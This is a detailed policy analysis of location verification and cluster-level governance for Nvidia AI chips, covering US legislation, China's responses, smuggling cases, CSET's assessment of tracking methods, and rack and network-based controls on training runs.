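According to a passage quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, the bill may not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Fund says the bill forbids kill switches, but this passage only prevents officials from using the bill to demand one. It doesn't by itself prevent a company from adding a kill switch, or Congress from requiring one later.

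The bill also goes beyond location checks. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Senate version would have the Commerce and Defense Departments study ways to alter how illegally acquired chips function. CSIS says the bill would require location verification within 180 days and could add further requirements within two years of a study. CSIS lists anti-tamper features and reduced performance as possible subjects of the study, but notes that the draft includes protections against disabling chips without due process.

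Accounts of the bill also differ on workload reports. The CAIS Action Fund says that the bill verifies where chips are, not what they compute, while Flynn objects to "workload verification methods" in what he calls its latest version. The two may have been writing about different drafts. Chips last for several years, so a cautious buyer has reason to consider how the rules could change while it still owns them. If it thinks a location check today makes a limit on use more likely in 2029, some of the cost of that limit belongs in *F* now.

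A government could reduce that fear by writing into law what the features may never do, or by letting outsiders inspect the software. Some fear would remain, because a later Congress can change the law.

### How China reacted

China objected to governance features before Nvidia had released any. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them (Fortune,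 2025).

A proposal in Congress was enough to create a problem for Nvidia in China. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended that October.

Other decisions fit a different motive, protecting domestic chipmakers. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Officials had concluded that Chinese processors were as good as the Nvidia chips that US rules allowed into the country. China would have this motive even if Nvidia's chips were perfectly trustworthy.

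The H200 is a better test, because it is much stronger than the H20 and Chinese designers have not matched it. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the United States began reviewing licence applications case by case in January 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

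Beijing then admitted the chips slowly. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a July 2026 account in The Information that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. They wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

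By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing capacity as all the Huawei chips in China at the end of 2025. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

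This pattern looks more like industrial policy than fear of backdoors. Beijing allowed the chips for training, where Chinese alternatives are weakest, and reserved inference for domestic processors, which can do it reasonably well. A government that mainly feared remote shutdown would hardly depend on the suspect chips to train its leading companies' models, and it would gain little by letting those companies run the chips abroad. Security may still explain part of the policy, because inference handles users' data and officials may care most about data inside China.

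Chinese companies' behaviour shows little distrust of Nvidia. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, cost more than 20 million yuan, even though Nvidia had said in 2025 that it would offer location software on Blackwell first. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

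Those prices suggest that companies' fear of tracking is small compared with their need for computing power. They don't prove that the buyers would accept a workload report or an off switch, since neither was compulsory on the chips on sale.

China's more recent complaints have been about access. On 3 November 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a new Nvidia rule requiring some data-centre partners to provide at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not know the details but called for fair, transparent and non-discriminatory cooperation, according to 每经网's *外交部回应“英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业”有关报道* (2026). Two weeks later the United States required licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic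 coercion"* (2026) reports that the ministry called this economic coercion and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests.

A compulsory feature would still give Beijing a convenient argument for excluding Nvidia. But Nvidia has less to lose in China than it once did. Licensed Hopper sales were only about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue in their best recent quarter. The graphics cards are worth more to Nvidia, which would have good reason to keep any new feature off them.

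### What happened with satellites

American rules have pushed buyers towards foreign suppliers before. In 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites onto its munitions list, which put their export under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Licensing became slower, and the rules restricted the sharing of technical information and tightly controlled launches in China. The rules also covered any foreign satellite that contained even one controlled American part.

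Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with "ITAR-free" satellites, built without controlled American components. Chinese rockets launched about half a dozen of them between the mid-2000s and 2012. By one often-quoted industry estimate, American companies' share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from about 83 per cent before the change to about 50 per cent by the mid-2000s.

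The rules probably caused only part of that fall. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s cut demand, European manufacturers were improving, and the world ordered only about twenty large communications satellites a year, so a few contracts could change market shares substantially. Estimates of the business lost to the rules vary. A US government survey of the space industry put lost foreign sales at roughly $600 million a year between 2003 and 2006. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, later put the loss at $21 billion for 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year.

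Avoiding American parts entirely was hard. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that included selling controlled parts used in supposedly ITAR-free satellites. Thales Alenia Space stopped offering ITAR-free satellites. The next year the United States moved most commercial satellites back to less restrictive rules.

The satellite rules could deny a buyer the product or launch it wanted, so they are much more like a limit on use than a location check. European companies could also build complete satellites already and had to replace only some components, whereas no supplier outside the United States and China makes frontier AI chips in comparable volumes. Chips from TSMC are also hard to free from American control, because US export rules can cover chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. So if a location check applied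 to every American designer, fewer customers would leave than the satellite case suggests.

The satellite case may understate how much buyers would switch to Nvidia's rivals if a strict limit applied only to Nvidia's chips. Alcatel needed several years to get its first ITAR-free satellites into orbit, but buyers who want to avoid a feature found only on Nvidia chips can already order from AMD or Google, if they can wait for delivery.

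### First responses to Nvidia's requirement

No neocloud that must now use Fleet Intelligence seems to have commented publicly in the days after Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026. The closest thing to a customer's response is still from Richard Rudometkin, the computer supplier's sales executive who was willing to adopt the tool. His company is not a neocloud, so it has less to lose from monitoring. He objected more to the new export licences than to the tool, and told Martin that the licences could end up "vilifying an entire region".

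Nvidia's 51 per cent rule had drawn a sharper response earlier that month. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes foreign cloud providers scrambling to respond and quotes the view that the rule "will definitely hurt business". The rule threatens revenue directly because some of these providers earn much of their money from Chinese customers. Those providers may object less to a location check than to losing these customers.

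While chips are this scarce, a neocloud that resents the requirement will probably accept it anyway, so orders will be weak evidence of neoclouds' attitudes for some time. The neoclouds with the most reason to leave Nvidia could instead sign contracts with AMD for delivery in 2028, when they expect to have more choice.

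## Would location checks on Nvidia chips alone stop smuggling?

Location checks on Nvidia chips alone would make smuggling riskier and more expensive, but they wouldn't stop it. Leaving out other designers' chips would weaken the checks only slightly, because almost every publicly known case of AI chip smuggling involves Nvidia's products. The larger gaps are that the checks do nothing about chips already in China unless the owners cooperate, they need investigators to follow up suspicious readings, and they can't detect a Chinese company that rents chips abroad.

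### What the cases and estimates show

Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have brought several large cases since early 2025.

| Case | Amount | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025: prosecutors charged three men with fraud | Servers worth $390 million | Reportedly Nvidia |
| Florida, November 2025: prosecutors charged four people | 400 chips sent to China; agents stopped two further shipments | Nvidia A100, H100 and H200 |
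| Texas, December 2025: a company and its owner pleaded guilty | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Nvidia H100 and H200 |
| New York, March 2026: prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Southeast Asian company, with at least $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks | Nvidia |

*Your Export Control Check Probably Ends At Delivery* (Hennis, 2026) describes charges against nine people over another 130 AI servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months.

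AMD appears much less often. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) names both Nvidia and AMD among the companies affected, so officials seem to consider AMD's chips worth watching. AMD chips may also have reached Russia. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) recounts a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia in six months. They were in a Dell server model that comes with either Nvidia's or AMD's chips.

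Estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary widely. CNAS (2023) simulated a determined smuggling effort and got results ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. CNAS (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 for 2024. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. That roughly matches Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, if the average smuggled chip was about 1.5 times as fast as an H100.

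All these estimates depend on a guess about how much smuggling nobody has detected. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that court cases and journalists had exposed more than ten schemes. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is still hidden, and ten times if nine-tenths is.

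Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap fits the smuggling route that prosecutors and journalists have described, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods traveling through a third port.

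### Why smugglers deal in Nvidia chips

Nvidia's chips are the easiest to divert because they change hands so often before reaching their users. Feldgoise notes that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Most of this trade happens outside the United States, where American police can't easily intervene. According to Transformer, a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears.

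*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Universities acquire some, and others arrive through Southeast Asia.

Chinese buyers also want Nvidia chips more than other foreign ones. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that Nvidia still had 55 per cent of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, down from about 95 per cent in 2022. Many Chinese engineers know Nvidia's CUDA software, and smuggled chips come without manufacturer support, so buyers have good reason to choose hardware their staff can already use.

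A smuggler would find it much harder to get TPUs or Trainium chips, because until 2026 there were hardly any resellers to deceive.

### How a ping shows where a chip is

Ping-based location verification works in six steps:

1. The regulator or the chip's designer records where each chip is supposed to be.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
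3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered.
5. It calculates the greatest distance from which the reply could have come. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.
6. If the recorded place is outside that area, or the chip doesn't answer, an investigator has a lead.

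Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the calculation in the fifth step is

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2.

If the signal travels only through optical fibre, a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. The 1,500-kilometre limit given earlier for the same delay is safer because it uses the speed of light in empty space, so it holds even if part of the connection is by radio.

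Suppose a landmark server in Singapore checks a chip that should be just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres if the signal travelled through fibre, or within 300 if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre and at least 13 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

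Cable detours and delays in network equipment make a chip look farther away than it is. An owner can create the same effect by slowing the chip's replies, but delay alone cannot make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it were in Johor. Mulligan points out that slowed replies would produce a suspiciously large area of possible locations, possibly the whole globe, which could alert a regulator.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned note that draws on interviews with seven professors, gives a median location error of under 100 kilometres. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city, and it could leave doubt about whether a chip near the Chinese border is inside China.

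Satellite navigation signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and they are fairly easy to fake. Engineers have already demonstrated the ping method on Nvidia's H100, using servers from Google's cloud.

### What CSET found

The most thorough public assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method on verifiability (whether an outsider can confirm the answer), accuracy (whether the answer is precise enough), security (whether cheating is hard) and repeatability (whether the check works again later).

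| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory software | A program lists the chips in the owner's servers | No |
| Satellite location | The chip's position comes from GPS or a similar system | No |
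| Network location | The networks the chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
| Ping-based verification | Landmarks time the chip's signed replies | Yes |

All the methods CSET rejected fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence combines an inventory with location data. If its location result relies mainly on what the operator's own server reports, Fleet Intelligence is closer to the rejected methods than to the one CSET recommends.

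The team compared the two surviving methods, pings and physical inspections, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Pings also scale better, because checking another thousand chips takes hardly any extra labour, whereas inspectors have to travel to each site. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up the leads from pings. Inspections alone can fail. In the New York indictment, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. Dummy servers could not have answered a ping correctly, because they would not have had a real chip's key to sign the landmark's message.

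CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". According to *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, CSET's design needs between 39 and 500 landmarks. Transformer quotes a price of $25,000 per landmark per year, so the smallest version would cost about $1 million a year. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

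However, landmarks probably cost less than the rest of the system, which includes writing and securing the code on the chips, keeping a register through every resale, and paying investigators. CSET considered putting the code that signs the replies in ordinary software, firmware, or new hardware. Software costs least but is least secure, while new hardware is the most secure but can't help with chips that Nvidia has already sold. CSET chose firmware as a compromise, although some export-controlled chips lack the protected area it would use.

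CSET makes three main recommendations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should at first let companies choose any method that meets the criteria, then decide after a trial whether to mandate one. A single body should be responsible for tracking where each chip belongs, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS should run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results.

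Contrary to the last recommendation, Nvidia currently runs the service itself, which gives it two reasons to overlook a missing chip that an outside operator wouldn't have. It profits from sales that a bad location report could jeopardize. It also risks penalties under US export law if it keeps selling to a customer it knows is diverting chips, so collecting better information increases its legal responsibility.

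CSET expects that location checks would give BIS leads to investigate and make smugglers spend money on getting around the system. Feldgoise said these costs could deter some smuggling, but nobody can know how much. CSET also thinks the method has significant weaknesses that have received too little attention.

One weakness of location checks is that a smuggler has physical access to the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary might extract the chip's secret key. They propose recognising each chip by tiny physical differences instead, and identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. Someone would have to repeat those tests on many thousands of chips before a regulator could rely on this method.

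False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Smuggling 450,000 chips in two years works out to about 19,000 a month. Suppose two million exported chips report regularly and 1 per cent stop each month because of repairs, network faults or moves. That would produce 20,000 false alarms a month, slightly more than the number of smuggled chips. BIS could concentrate on sites where hundreds of chips stop reporting together, which would make large schemes easier to find than small ones, but it has few investigators to send.

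R Street Institute also worries that location checks would make the chips themselves less secure, and adds that hackers could attack the landmarks. Overloading the landmarks would temporarily prevent the regulator from checking where chips are, but it would not by itself reveal what customers were computing.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how hard it is to prove diversion without such records. Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Bloomberg later put Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion, and senators asked Jensen Huang about the company on 3 December 2026. Kondi's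 report also maps Megaspeed's ownership.

Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of diversion. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He acknowledged that recent media reports raised more questions and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so.

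These statements describe what Nvidia believed, and they could be true even if many of the chips reached China. But Huang's position has changed a lot. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He has now told senators that smuggling is too complex for any one company to stop, and offered to share information with the government.

In his opening statement, according to Hendrix, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, raised concerns that American chips were going to Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check could help tell these apart in a case like Megaspeed's. If checks showed that all the chips Megaspeed bought were in its data centres, investigators could stop looking for smuggled hardware and start asking who was renting the chips. If checks could not confirm that thousands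 of them were there, investigators would know which serial numbers to trace. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists the number of diverted chips among the questions that remain open after the hearing.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train on Nvidia chips without importing any, by renting them abroad. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 22,000 H100s takes 90 days, or 47.5 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at an assumed $3 an hour would cost about $140 million. Buying them at $40,000 each, including the servers, would cost $880 million before any smuggler's mark-up. Renting is much cheaper for a single run, and until recently it was often legal, because US export rules mainly covered the movement of chips rather than their use over the internet.

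A location check would not show who controls a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

Congress was considering limits on remote access when Tang and Tran (2026) reviewed the rules in February in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. The Commerce Department acted before Congress did, issuing a regulation in November to restrict China's remote use of advanced computing (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The controls cover remote access in the same five countries as the new rules on chip shipments, including Singapore and Malaysia, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026).

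Rules that cover five countries could move the business to a sixth. Nvidia's decision to apply the remote-access rules worldwide should make that harder, but a cloud company that rents out AMD chips hasn't promised to do the same. Nvidia also supports a law that would give the rules a firmer legal basis. Enforcing the rules will depend on checking customer records, payments and company ownership, since a Chinese developer could rent through a subsidiary or a broker. Workload reports might show that someone was training a very large model, but not who it was.

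Location checks also can't correct a bad licensing decision. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. Those chips would pass a location check if they stayed where the licence allowed.

### What smuggled chips could train

Dividing the value of a smuggling scheme by $40,000 per chip gives a rough idea of how much training it could support. The table treats each chip as one H100 and assumes that all the chips end up in one cluster that runs for 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation. It therefore tends to overstate how much training the smuggled chips could support, although it doesn't account for newer chips being faster than the H100.

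| Source of chips | Approximate number | Possible training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The 130 servers, with eight chips each | 1,040 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Texas case | 4,000 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Singapore case | 10,000 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| New York case, if all the servers reached China | 62,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI's median for all smuggling | 660,000 H100e | 3 × 10²⁷ |

One large smuggling network could supply enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which has been enough to train some frontier models. No single case involved nearly enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ operations, the size of GPT-6 Astra's. A run that large would need a third of all smuggled computing capacity in one place, but the chips have gone to many different buyers.

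Smuggling probably matters more for China's total capacity than for its largest training run. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, estimated in 2025 that smuggled chips provided between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training models, and Epoch AI's median estimate is about a third. Even scattered chips can run experiments, serve users and generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Without smuggled chips, Chinese labs would have to ration these uses more strictly.

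Legal imports could soon matter as much as smuggling. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 have nearly as much computing capacity as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips. If Beijing let all of them in, the added capacity would cancel out years of better enforcement. Tang and Tran argue that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's efforts to build its own chips.

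How much location checks could achieve also depends on the goal. Smugglers have recently brought in roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents a year. If the checks stopped half of them, the remaining 150,000 could still perform 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. To leave too few for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the checks would have to stop about 93 per cent, far more than anyone expects.

A more realistic aim is to keep Chinese developers from matching the largest American runs. The stock of smuggled chips in 2025 could support at most about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, they would pass that about eight months after reaching GPT-6 Astra's size. To keep up, smugglers would need a growing supply of new chips, on which the checks would work best.

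### Could smugglers turn to other suppliers?

AMD, the obvious alternative, doesn't sell enough chips to replace Nvidia on the grey market. Nvidia accounts for more than 90 per cent of American designers' sales to outside buyers, so AMD had sold at most about 1.4 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Meta owned 0.46 million of those. To match the median estimate for smuggled Nvidia chips, smugglers would have needed about two-thirds of the rest, much of which went to large cloud companies that are unlikely to resell it.

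A smaller shift to AMD chips is quite possible. AMD chips equivalent to 22,000 H100s would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and that is less than 2 per cent of AMD's sales to date. The buyer would have to adapt its software without help from AMD's engineers, but coding agents have made that easier. Smugglers will also have more chips to divert as AMD's sales grow, although most of the capacity AMD has announced is for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

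Older Nvidia chips may be an easier substitute than AMD chips. Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest Hopper chips, and owners could resell them as they upgrade. An H100 from 2023 is much slower than a new Blackwell, but it runs the same software, so a Chinese buyer might well prefer it to an unfamiliar AMD chip. So for the next few years, the lack of checks on older Nvidia chips could matter more to smugglers than the lack of checks on AMD's.

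TPUs are becoming slightly easier to divert now that some sit in data centres Google doesn't run. But there are few known buyers, and they buy thousands of complete racks for sites in the United States. A smuggler who got hold of a few TPUs would also need Google's networking hardware and software to build a useful cluster.

Smugglers can also supply parts for Chinese chips. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. If these were Ascend logic dies, they would be enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs, which use two each. Location checks could not have caught this, because a bare die has no working firmware to answer a ping.

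## Could Nvidia's racks and networks be used to govern whole clusters?

Nvidia's racks and networks could help a willing developer show how many chips were used in a training run, which no single chip can report. They would do much less to limit a developer that objects. Some of the largest chip owners connect Nvidia's racks with other companies' equipment or their own, and new training methods need far less communication between racks. Nvidia also invites other designers to build chips for its racks, but so far this could extend governance only to some of Amazon's future chips.

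### What Nvidia sells besides chips

Nvidia now sells frontier labs complete racks. The current one, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). NVLink switches inside the rack let every GPU exchange data directly with every other. The rack also contains network cards and BlueField data processing units (DPUs), which take over networking, storage and security work from the CPUs. To connect racks, Nvidia sells InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, and its own Ethernet equipment, Spectrum-X.

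Links inside the rack are much faster than links out of it. The table lists bandwidth per GPU in terabytes per second, counting both directions.

| System | GPUs joined by NVLink | NVLink speed | Speed out of the server or rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Blackwell NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3 | 0.45 |

The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's current specification. Nvidia originally announced an NVLink speed of 3.6 terabytes per second. In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that the next system, the VR300 NVL576, would join 144 GPUs. The 576 in its name is the number of pieces of silicon inside those GPUs.

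### Why a single chip can't report a training run

A Rubin GPU can perform 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second in training, about nine times as many as an H100. At 30 per cent utilisation, one rack could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 34 racks for those 90 days, and a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need about 340.

Each chip in such a run does ordinary matrix multiplication, and Petrie and Aarne point out that this work need not look unusual. Even a perfect count of each chip's operations would not give the size of the run unless someone knew which counts to add together.

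Network traffic can help show whether racks are training a model together or serving a finished one. The chips in a conventional training run exchange updates after each step, so traffic among hundreds of racks rises and falls together. When a developer serves a finished model, each copy works mostly on its own.

### What cluster-level features could prove

| Proposal | What it measures | Where the check sits | What it could prove |
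|---|---|---|---|
| Attesting a whole rack | Identity and software state of the rack's processors | Security hardware in the rack | The work ran on genuine chips in an approved state |
| Reporting cluster size | Which devices exchange data | Management software, network cards, switches or separate taps | How many chips could have worked on one model |
| Restricting fast links | Whether each link leads to an approved chip | GPUs, network cards or switches | No larger group of chips had fast connections |

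**Attesting a whole rack** builds on confidential computing. According to StorageReview, Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first system to extend Nvidia's version across an entire rack, and it encrypts every connection inside, including NVLink. With one attestation per rack, a run on 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 instead of 12,500. These attestations would still not show whether all the racks were training the same model or how many operations they performed.

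**Reporting cluster size** would fill the first of those gaps. O'Gara and colleagues think the easiest source, if the operator cooperates, is the management software that data centres already run, which lists the devices in a cluster. An uncooperative operator might tamper with that software. Network cards and switches are harder to alter, but each has information only about the devices next to it, so someone would have to combine their reports.

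Petrie and Aarne describe a way to get the whole picture before a run begins:

1. The operator declares which devices will exchange data.
2. A security processor beside each accelerator asks an outside authority for permission to connect to the devices on its list.
3. The authority sends back an approval and the public keys of those devices, and can set limits on bandwidth or time.
4. Each security processor creates a key for its outgoing data and sends it only to the approved devices.
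5. Other devices cannot decrypt the data.

The authority would then have a record of every approved cluster. This record would give only an upper limit on the number of chips in a training run, since some chips in the cluster may do other work.

Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the security processor in the network card, because operators could add a new card to existing servers. Nvidia's BlueField-4 would be an obvious candidate. It already gives operators a single point from which to set up and isolate large AI systems, but a regulator could rely on it only if operators could not replace its software.

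A verifier who didn't trust Nvidia could install separate taps on the network cables. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident taps that store random samples of the data entering and leaving accelerators. Tapping the links between servers is feasible, but tapping NVLink would be very difficult. Confidential computing makes a rack's attestation more trustworthy, but it would also encrypt the sampled data, so the verifier couldn't read it without the developer's help.

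*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the device at the edge of the data centre instead. At sites with 100,000 accelerators or more, it would record a fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving, and the developer would have to keep the underlying data for later checks. The design is mainly for checking models that serve outside customers. Training traffic inside the data centre would not cross its edge, so an inspector would need further taps on the internal network to observe training directly.

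**Restricting fast links** between chips is the most ambitious proposal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described letting chips in an approved group communicate at full speed while drastically slowing their links to all other chips. The group could be permanent, or a regulator could adjust its size.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets a goal of making large training runs about 100 times slower. It suggests that groups of around a hundred chips might work, because large training runs use thousands. Much smaller groups would prevent legitimate use. For example, Meta's Llama 3 405B with 16-bit weights doesn't fit on a server with eight H100s. Nvidia already sells groups of roughly the proposed size as Vera Rubin racks, and the model would take up only about 4 per cent of one rack's memory.

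But a limit on the number of chips gets weaker with every generation. Seventy-two Rubin GPUs can do about nine times as much training as 72 H100s. One rack of these Rubin GPUs could reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold Anthropic recommends for rules on large developers, in about ten months without exchanging data with another rack.

The encryption hardware for such a limit is now partly in place. The H100 could encrypt its link to the main processor but not NVLink, and Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting all its NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Vera Rubin already encrypts NVLink. The limit still needs a rule that the GPU will accept keys only from an outside authority, and firmware that enforces it.

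O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to get around a limit. An owner could send data through the main processor instead of NVLink, though this would be slower. The owner could also split the training among several approved groups of chips and tamper with only the few chips that carry combined updates between groups, which would be much cheaper than breaking the protection on every chip. Repairs would be a problem even for honest owners, because the system would need a secure way to admit replacement chips.

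The United States has tried a moderate limit of this kind. Its October 2022 export rules covered fast chips only if their links could also carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, an H100 with its NVLink speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and reported setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. The United States dropped the bandwidth criterion in October 2023. DeepSeek's skilled engineers evidently coped with the slower NVLink, but the H800 kept its normal connections between servers, so we can infer little from this about a severe limit.

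### Networks that Nvidia doesn't control

Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services, said in December 2026 that Amazon had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add 2 million more in the next two years. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon connects its new Vera Rubin systems through its own Elastic Fabric Adapter network and Nitro cards. Nvidia could attest each rack, but Amazon's equipment would hold the information about which racks were working together.

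Other large owners differ in whether they use Nvidia's networking equipment. Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s, which it connected with Ethernet switches from Arista and switches it designed itself. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 uses Nvidia's Spectrum-X. Petrie and Aarne think hyperscalers could replace their network systems with ones that support governance features, but at considerable cost.

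A check in Nvidia's switches would be easier to avoid than one in its GPUs, because a data-centre owner could buy switches from Arista or Broadcom and keep its GPUs, its CUDA software and most of its training code. Nvidia could prevent this by adding a check to the GPU that blocks it from exchanging data through unapproved equipment. Owners such as Amazon would probably resist, because that would give a supplier control over how they build their data centres.

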